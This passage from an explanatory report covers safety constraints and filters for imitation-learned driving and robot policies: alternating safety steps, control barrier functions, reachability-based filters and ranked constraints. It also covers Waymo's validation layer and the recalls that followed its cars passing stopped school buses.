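2. Several safety steps move them towards the nearest safe action, which the program works out again before each step. Where an action is already safe, the target is the action itself.

In the example, an imitation step might move the clone from 10 degrees to 10.2. If each safety step halves the excess, eight of them reduce it to less than a thousandth of a degree. The number of safety steps per imitation step grows slowly from one to eight during training.

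In the racing task, a program searches for the safe action nearest to the clone's choice by trying 57 candidates around it. It accepts a candidate if the car could then brake and steer back to the centre line without leaving a slightly narrowed track. The finished clone drives without this check, unlike the systems in the next section.

The demonstrator was again a controller, and DAgger collected the data. It drove fast but came too close to the edge, breaking the limits in 26% of its own test episodes. An episode lasted up to 12 laps, about a minute, and counted as a violation if the car strayed more than 0.55 m from the centre line or pointed more than 90 degrees away from the track's direction. All the drivers in the table drove without a safety check:

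| | Violating episodes | Lap time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 31 of 120 (25.8%) | 5.171 |
| Plain cloning | 55 of 360 (15.3%) | 5.144 |
| Cloning the demonstrator's corrected actions | 24 of 360 (6.7%) | 5.189 |
| Weighted penalty, best weight | 21 of 360 (5.8%) | 5.136 |
| Weighted penalty, equal number of safety calculations | 41 of 720 (5.7%) | 5.192 |
| Alternating, safe targets fixed during each cycle | 44 of 720 (6.1%) | 5.142 |
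| Alternating, safe targets updated at every step | 7 of 720 (1.0%) | 5.139 |

The alternating method reduced violations from 15% to 1% without slowing the car. Correcting the demonstrations beforehand was not enough, because a clone that copies safe actions can still err in a dangerous direction.

The weighted penalty was also hard to tune. Raising its weight from 0.1 to 10 made the laps slower and increased violations from 5.8% to 20.7%. With the alternating method, the weight sets only the size of the safety steps. Weights of 1 or less left about 13% of episodes in violation because the corrections were incomplete when training ended. Weights of 10 and 100 left 1.0% and 1.7%. An engineer can therefore choose a large value without searching for the exact one. However, the two methods used different optimisation procedures for their safety terms, so the comparison does not isolate the effect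 of alternating.

The schedule requires extra computation during training. On average over the whole run, it makes about six safety steps for each imitation step, and each safety step requires a new search for safe actions. The extra computation alone does not explain the result, since training with a penalty and the same number of safety calculations still led to nearly six times as many violations.

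A rate of 1%, or one violation in about an hour and three-quarters of driving, is low for a racing clone but not for a vehicle with people near it. All seven violations came from two of the six training runs, so whether an engineer who trained only once saw any would depend on luck.

### Why the theory does not explain the result

Cao and Borrelli prove that, under certain conditions, the clone's actions in the training situations approach the safe set as the number of safety steps grows. Let $d$ be the average distance between the demonstrated actions and the nearest safe ones, $\kappa$ the share of each imitation step that goes astray, and $\kappa_S$ the same for each safety step. The clone then ends up within

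$$\frac{\kappa + \kappa_S}{1 - \kappa - \kappa_S}\, d$$

of the best safe imitation, provided that $\kappa + \kappa_S$ is less than 1. If the shares are 0.1 and 0.2, for example, the distance is at most 0.43 times $d$.

Steps go wrong because one network produces all the actions, so changing its response near the wall also changes its responses elsewhere. In a simpler control problem where about 70% of the training situations needed correction, the alternating method worked much as the theory predicts. Almost no runs left the permitted region, regardless of how many safety steps were used.

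In racing, only 6–7.5% of the situations needed correction. Situations that needed no correction accounted for 88–95% of the squared change that the safety steps made, which puts $\kappa_S$ at about 0.94 or more. Cao and Borrelli state that the conditions of their theorem do not hold in this task.

Cao and Borrelli traced the improvement to the training data, which under DAgger depends on how the policy drives. A plain clone trained from scratch on data from a run of the alternating method broke the limits in 3.6% of episodes, compared with 31% for one trained on data from an ordinary cloning run. The safety steps seem to work mainly by leading the car, during training, into situations where the demonstrator's actions are safer to copy. The researchers did not repeat the test with data from the penalty method, so they cannot say whether its data were worse. They also recommend keeping a run-time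 check as a fallback, since even the theorem covers only the training situations.

### A human driver on the highway

The demonstrations for both racing cars came from controllers, whose errors may differ from a person's. *Safe Imitation Learning on Real-Life Highway Data for Human-like Autonomous Driving* (Acerbo, Alirezaei and colleagues, 2021) tried a related approach on human driving. One person drove a Toyota Prius naturally for about half an hour along 29 km of highway-like road. The team removed lane changes, vehicles cutting in, and stretches with no vehicle ahead from the recording, leaving only examples of following another car in lane.

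Their clone plans a smooth curve defined by a few control points. Such a curve always stays within the area that the points enclose, so the team could limit the whole path by limiting the points. They added a penalty to the imitation loss for each point that approaches or crosses a lane boundary, or that lies beyond the predicted position of the vehicle ahead. If $z$ is the distance in metres by which a point exceeds a limit, negative while it is inside, the penalty is

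$$1000 \,\ln(1+e^{z}).$$

The penalty is 313 at a point 1 m inside the boundary and 1,313 at a point 1 m outside. This is a soft constraint, and it also affects the clone well inside the lane. The sum of the two boundary penalties is lowest at the centre, so the term pulls the clone towards the middle as well as keeping it off the edges.

For safety, the team tested the clones in simulation, with a detailed model of the car and a reconstruction of a recorded drive left out of training. The plain clone drifted out of its lane after a few seconds. The constrained clone stayed in the lane and followed the human's general pattern, but without the quick small adjustments.

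The team then put both clones on an artificial bend behind a vehicle travelling at a constant speed between 25 and 32 m/s. A run failed if the car left its lane or came within one second of a collision. The constrained clone completed some runs that the plain clone could not, but it still broke the limits in scenarios 4, 6 and 7. Acerbo and colleagues note that the vehicle ahead was close to its minimum speed in these cases, so the time to collision was short from the start. The training penalty may also have contributed. It discourages planning a path through the vehicle ahead but sets no minimum time to collision, so the clone could satisfy it and still fail the test.

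The study supports part of the racing result. A plain clone of a human driver can leave its lane almost at once, and a written limit can prevent this without more help from the driver. The evidence comes from half an hour of driving by one person and a small set of simulated tests, and it does not show that the alternating method would work as well with human drivers. In racing, that method's gain came from the data DAgger collected. A controller can provide thousands of labels for DAgger, but Acerbo and colleagues ruled DAgger out for their human driver.

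## Robot arms and robotaxis: checking a learned action before it is carried out

Limits built into training make violations rarer but do not rule them out. The best racing clone still broke the track limits in 1% of its episodes. A safety filter checks each of the policy's actions just before the machine carries it out, and changes or blocks any that would break a constraint. The filter does not change the policy, so an engineer can add one to a finished clone or use it to enforce a limit that no demonstration contains.

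### The closest safe action

Most filters interfere as little as possible. If the clone proposes the action $a_{\text{clone}}$, the machine carries out

$$a^{*} = \arg\min_{a}\ \|a - a_{\text{clone}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to the constraint,}$$

which Zhang, Li and da Silva (2026), in *Latent Barrier Steering*, give as the standard form. A proposal that already satisfies the constraint goes through unchanged.

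"Do not touch the wall" is too weak a constraint for this purpose, because a robot can satisfy it at every step until it is moving too fast to stop. A control barrier function also limits how quickly the robot may use up its margin. It is a function $h(s)$ that is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. In the simplest case, it is the distance to the nearest obstacle. For a machine that acts in steps, the condition is

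$$h(s_{t+1}) \ge (1-\gamma)\,h(s_t),$$

where $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is the largest share of the margin that one step may use.

Suppose a robot is 2 m from a wall and $\gamma$ is 0.2. The next margin must be at least 1.6 m, so the robot may move at most 0.4 m closer. If the clone proposes 0.7 m, the filter cuts the movement to 0.4 m. If the robot keeps moving as far as the filter allows, its next two steps are 0.32 m and 0.256 m. After $n$ steps the margin is at least $2 \times 0.8^n$ metres, which shrinks but never reaches zero.

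This works only if the robot always has an available action that satisfies the condition. After a step of 0.4 m, its next step can be at most 0.32 m. If braking can shorten each step by only 0.05 m, the robot will move at least 0.35 m and violate the condition. For a machine with momentum, $h$ therefore has to include speed as well as distance, so that a fast approach counts as a small margin.

The filter also needs an accurate measurement of the margin. Suppose the sensor reads 0.3 m too high throughout an approach to a wall, showing 2 m when the wall is 1.7 m away. If the clone keeps moving forward by the largest step the filter allows, the reading after eight steps is 0.34 m and the true distance is less than 4 cm. The ninth step can close almost 7 cm, so the robot hits the wall even though every step passed the check. Subtracting 0.3 m from each reading would prevent the collision. But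 whenever the sensor is accurate, the robot would stop 0.3 m short of everything, including objects it is supposed to pick up.

An error in the model of the machine has a similar effect. For instance, if the wheels slip, a command to move 0.4 m might move the robot 0.5 m. Gahlawat, Aboudonia and colleagues (2025) point out in *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning* that such errors and outside disturbances can put a machine in unfamiliar situations even if it copies the demonstrator perfectly.

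### A barrier learned from people

It is easy to write down the distance to a wall, but harder to specify how close a robot with a knife may come to a particular person's arm. The programs in the obstacle-course experiments inferred unstated limits from what people avoided. In *Enhancing Safety in Learning from Demonstration Algorithms via Control Barrier Function Shielding*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) instead ask people to show the limits directly.

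Their system, SECURE, uses demonstrations of the task together with examples of safe and "near-dangerous" states. Nobody has to demonstrate real harm. A person can move an arm around the stationary robot and show which distances feel too close. These states form a buffer that the robot would have to cross before it could hurt anyone. A neural network then learns $h$ by minimising

$$\sum_{s\ \text{safe}} \max(-h(s),\,0) \;+\; \sum_{s\ \text{near-dangerous}} \max(h(s),\,0).$$

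A safe state with a value of −0.2 adds 0.2 to the loss, while a safe state with any positive value adds nothing.

At run time, the filter draws a batch of actions from the policy, predicts where each would lead, and discards those that fail the barrier condition. It averages the rest to stay close to the policy's original behaviour. If the average fails, the robot takes the nearest action that passed. If too few actions pass, the filter widens its search and draws again.

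The loss controls only the sign of $h$. The barrier condition also depends on how fast $h$ falls as danger approaches, and nothing in the training makes it fall early enough for the robot to stop. The case for SECURE therefore rests on experiments, and Yang and colleagues claim only empirical assurance. They ran three comparisons:

- A simulated car had to reach a target among 16 randomly moving cars. The researchers collected demonstrations with an existing procedure that discards runs with collisions, and treated any state within a set distance of another car as near-dangerous.
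- A simulated robot arm had to push a top-heavy block without toppling it. The researchers steered the arm by keyboard, and recorded 1,476 near-dangerous states in which it pushed too high, too fast or both.
- A real arm had to cut food beside a person. The researchers guided it by hand and recorded 450 near-dangerous states.

SECURE uses a policy learned through adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, a method related to the closed-loop imitation used at Waymo. The table gives the percentage of runs that succeeded, then the percentage that were dangerous. The difference between the last two columns shows the filter's effect.

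| Task | Plain cloning | Adversarial method, no filter | SECURE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car in traffic | 17.9 / 65.7 | 46.8 / 75.4 | 49.2 / 4.2 |
| Pushing a block | 22.7 / 72.3 | 52.9 / 31.3 | 96.6 / 0.0 |
| Cutting food | 70 / 100 | 80 / 100 | 90 / 0 |

The filter removed most of the danger without lowering success on any task. In the block task, it raised success from 53% to 97%, probably because toppling the block had been a common way to fail. In traffic, success hardly changed and half the runs still failed; the filter blocks dangerous actions but does not teach the car to find its target. The cutting test had only ten runs per method, too few to establish how safe the robot is.

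The search for alternatives mattered a great deal. A variant that kept drawing actions from the unchanged policy, and took a random action when it reached its limit, raised the share of dangerous runs in traffic by 68 percentage points. Training the policy and the barrier together also worked badly, because the policy had to adapt to a barrier that kept changing.

A learned barrier can make mistakes even when its training labels are correct. In a simple navigation problem with a known correct barrier, Yang and colleagues trained the network on 1,600 correctly labelled states, and it still classified 4.1% of the unsafe states as safe. They also report strong results when up to half the labels in two of the tasks were wrong. Those results are hard to accept as evidence of a robust barrier. When two labels are equally common, random errors in half of them leave no information, so something other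 than the labels must have kept the robot safe.

Twelve volunteers then taught a real arm to set down a cup of coffee while they reached for a book. Each spent less than an hour guiding the arm and showing how close they would let it come and how far it could tilt the cup. The researchers trained versions of the policy and the barrier on one person's data and on everyone's. Average safety ratings were highest (35.4 out of 42) with a shared policy and a personal barrier, and lowest (31.3) when both were personal. With the shared barrier, one volunteer thought the robot was far too cautious, and another felt it was aiming the cup at their face.

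The pattern is plausible because pooling can average out slips in how people carry a cup, while people really differ in how close they want a robot to come. But the differences between the conditions were not statistically significant, and nobody rated the robot without a filter.

### Never moving without a way to stop

Jung, Anthony and colleagues (2024), in *RAIL*, wrote the limits by hand and asked how strict enforcement affects a policy's performance. Their filter uses reachability analysis, which calculates every position that a machine could occupy during a period of time. Each round has four steps:

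1. The policy plans 32 actions, of which the robot will carry out the first 8 or 16 before it plans again.
2. The filter calculates the volume that the robot could sweep through during those first actions, erring on the large side.
3. If this volume touches no obstacle, the filter looks for a failsafe plan, a collision-free way to stop from where those actions end.
4. If it finds one, the robot carries out the actions and keeps the failsafe plan in reserve. If either check fails, the robot follows the failsafe plan from the previous round.

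The robot therefore starts a movement only after checking a way to end it. The swept volume, which is all the space the arm passes through, matters because an arm can be clear of a wine glass at two successive moments and hit it in between. Suppose a joint is at 30 degrees, turning at 20 degrees per second, and can speed up by at most 100 degrees per second every second. After a tenth of a second, it can have reached at most 32.5 degrees. Jung and colleagues take the maximum acceleration from the demonstrations and add a small allowance, so the calculation would be wrong for a joint that accelerated much harder than it did in the demonstrations.

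The table gives results from two simulated tasks. A run counts as a safe success if the robot reaches the goal without ever breaking a limit. ACT is a policy that commits to several actions at a time.

| Task | Controller | Success | Safe success | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | Diffusion policy | 100% | 15% | 278 |
| Maze | Diffusion policy, soft guidance | 100% | 18% | 285 |
| Maze | Failsafe planner alone | 58% | 58% | 692 |
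| Maze | Diffusion policy with RAIL | 97% | 97% | 310 |
| Placing a can | Diffusion policy | 78% | 58% | 723 |
| Placing a can | Diffusion policy with RAIL | 68% | 68% | 1,385 |
| Placing a can | ACT | 74% | 62% | 1,435 |
| Placing a can | ACT with RAIL | 58% | 58% | 1,294 |

The gain in the maze is large partly because the researchers chose test-time limits that the recorded runs had broken. Soft guidance, which nudges the policy towards actions that a classifier labels safe, barely helped. The failsafe planner kept to the limits but often failed to find the goal because it plans only a short way ahead.

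The can task is a fairer test, since all 184 demonstrations were safe. Without the filter, the policies often pushed clutter aside to reach the can. Both policies completed fewer tasks with the limits enforced. Safe completions rose for the diffusion policy and fell slightly for ACT.

Jung and colleagues also compared eight versions of each policy at each planning interval. For the diffusion policy, the filter raised safe success by an average of 9 percentage points when the robot replanned every 8 actions, and by 2 points when it replanned every 16. For ACT, the filter raised safe success by an average of 2 points at the shorter interval and lowered it by 7 at the longer one. Frequent planning may help because the policy can produce a different plan soon after the filter rejects one.

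The filter's effect on individual versions ranged from a gain of 16 points to a loss of 18. The policies that did best without the filter tended to do worse with it, because some of their success had come from breaking the limits. Some weaker policies improved, and Jung and colleagues suggest this was because the filter made them move more carefully in tight spaces. Each version had only about 50 trials, so part of this spread is probably chance. The diffusion policy also needed almost twice as many steps with the filter, because the filter kept rejecting its plans.

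For a test on a real arm, the team trained a diffusion policy on 75 demonstrations recorded by remote control. The arm carried a bottle past wine glasses and stacked blocks safely with the filter and broke the limits without it, but the team does not report the number of trials. Planning and checking took about 0.42 seconds per round and assumed that obstacles stay still, whereas a hand moving at 1 m/s would travel 42 cm in that time.

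### When no action satisfies every constraint

Constraints can also conflict. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 0.6 m in front of a small car travelling at 1.8 m/s, and one constraint requires the car to avoid a collision. To stop from speed $v$ within distance $d$, the car must brake at $v^2/(2d)$ or more, which is 2.7 m/s² here. If another constraint limits acceleration and braking to 2.5 m/s², no braking action satisfies both.

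*Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning* (Andrews, Carpentier and Sathya, 2026) studies this conflict for constraints imposed in training, but the same choice arises with a filter. If both violations have the same squared penalty, the best compromise is to brake at 2.6 m/s², which violates both constraints. If the pedestrian constraint has 45 times the weight, the car brakes at about 2.696 m/s², almost enough to stop in time.

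Their method ranks the pedestrian constraint above the acceleration limit. Over 15 rounds of training, the weight on the acceleration limit falls from 1/3 to 1/45 of the weight on the pedestrian constraint. The researchers prove that, for a well-behaved class of problems, the policy satisfies the top constraint, breaks the lower one as little as possible, and then imitates the demonstrator as closely as it can within those limits. Neural networks generally fall outside that class, so the researchers also ran a simulation.

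The demonstrator was a program with random errors in its steering and acceleration. When a pedestrian appeared, it braked at a randomly chosen strength, which was not always enough. Collision rates were:

| Driver | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 18% |
| Clone with only the acceleration limit | 31% |
| Clone with both constraints at equal rank | 14% |
| Clone with the pedestrian constraint ranked first | 0% |

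A well-meant limit on harsh braking therefore made the cloned policy more dangerous than the human driver it imitated. Discarding the demonstrations that broke the limit would not have solved this, because those were the ones that showed an emergency stop.

Ranking constraints helps only if the system can violate the lower-ranked one. A car can exceed a comfort limit, but not the grip of its tyres on a wet road. When grip is the limit, the filter has to act earlier and slow the car before it reaches the crossing.

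### Safe but stuck

Taking the closest safe action can leave a robot stuck even when another safe route is open. Suppose some recordings show people passing a table on the left and others show them passing on the right. The clone chooses the left, but someone has since put a box there. The safe path closest to the clone's plan may stop in front of the box, although the way round the right is open.

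Zhang and colleagues measured this in November 2026 by testing three existing filters that repair a planned path. The tests covered simulated open-floor navigation, a maze, and path planning for a robot arm, with three sets of new forbidden areas in each. The filters kept 98–100% of the paths safe, but at most 53% of the repaired paths reached the goal in any test, and often none did. RAIL did much better in its mazes, perhaps because its policy could keep making new plans until one passed.

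In Zhang and colleagues' own method, a short code sets which kind of route the planner takes. The program first adjusts the code to increase the smallest margin along the path, which can switch the route from left to right, and then repairs any remaining violations. All of the resulting paths were safe, and 82–100% reached the goal. In the tests where the researchers adjusted the code without the repair, at least 80% of the paths were unsafe.

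Choosing the route took between 0.35 and 4.5 seconds, which is acceptable before an arm starts to move but too slow for a car in traffic. The guarantee also covers only the planned path, which for the robot arm is the path of its hand. The arm could still hit something with its elbow, or with its hand if the hand strays from the plan.

### Waymo's validation layer

According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the company's robotaxis have an independent on-board layer that checks every path the main driving system proposes against "hard physics-based constraints and traffic laws". The layer acts as a backstop if a path breaks a limit or risks a collision. Waymo calls this design "non-negotiable" for driverless cars at scale, because it is hard to understand how a single network that turns camera images into steering reaches its decisions.

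Unlike RAIL's filter, the layer is itself partly learned. Waymo describes it as AI-based and says it draws on reinforcement learning and ideas from generative AI. Some learning is hard to avoid, because although a program can calculate whether a path leaves enough room to brake, it has to recognise whether a bus is picking up children, and it can get that wrong.

Waymo offers its general safety data as evidence. Its chief safety officer said that Waymo has 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). This figure measures the performance of the whole vehicle, including its sensors, maps and driving system. The company does not say how often the checking layer intervenes, how often it blocks a good path, or how the cars would perform without it.

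### Stopped school buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop, and stay stopped, for a school bus showing its stop signals. Waymo's cars have repeatedly broken rules of this kind. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which opened the US regulator's investigation, describes an incident in Atlanta on 22 September 2025. A driverless Waymo car stopped for a bus, then drove round the front of it, near children who were getting off, and past its extended stop arm. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from the NHTSA official Tanya Topka to Waymo that November, mentions 19 incidents that the Austin school district had documented as breaches of state and city law.

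Waymo explained the problem in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software includes features that keep the car from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. These features had caused no such problem until a release dated August 2025 changed how the system predicts other road users' intentions. After that, cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes judged that they were in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved off. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 related citations and no collisions. The new software no longer puts getting out of the way above staying stopped for the bus, so the remedy was partly a change of ranking, as in Andrews and colleagues' simulation.

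NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes a later incident with a different cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus and sent a query to a remote human assistant about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. As with the sensor that overstated the margin, a correct rule does not help when its input is wrong.

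In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into whether the recall had worked. The regulator says most of the incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). The query covers 2,895 vehicles, and NHTSA has not reached a finding. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo has since recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 cars over closed freeway lanes and police hand signals.

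These documents show that the cars broke a written traffic law many times and that nothing on board stopped them. They do not discuss the validation layer, so we cannot tell from them whether the layer lacked the school-bus rule, misread the scene or failed in some other way.

They also show how little general safety data can reveal about compliance with a single rule. According to NHTSA, Waymo was driving about two million miles a week in October 2025. The 12 citations fell within about seven weeks, or roughly one per 1.2 million miles. Citations undercount violations, but even a much higher violation rate would not appear in injury statistics as long as nobody was hit.

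### The argument for trusting the learned system

Waymo accepts part of the case against hand-written structure. It replaced many specialised modules with a few large models, saying that this "lets the data, rather than brittle human priors, determine what is relevant". It makes an exception for the validation layer. Someone who took the same reasoning further would remove that layer too, because they would expect a large enough model to learn the rules and their exceptions, and a separate check to block good actions and fail in cases its designers did not foresee.

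RAIL's filter lowered the number of completed tasks, and the path filters that Zhang and colleagues tested often left the robot short of its goal. The recall shows another kind of brittleness. A long-standing feature for priority vehicles began to cause violations when engineers changed a different part of the software.

The unfiltered policies in these experiments were small, so their frequent violations are weak evidence of what a very large model would do. None of the studies compares a large driving system with and without a separate check on the same roads. But a larger model would still learn from human drivers, who may make the same mistakes. When the Waymo car passed the school bus in Austin in January, five other vehicles also passed the bus.
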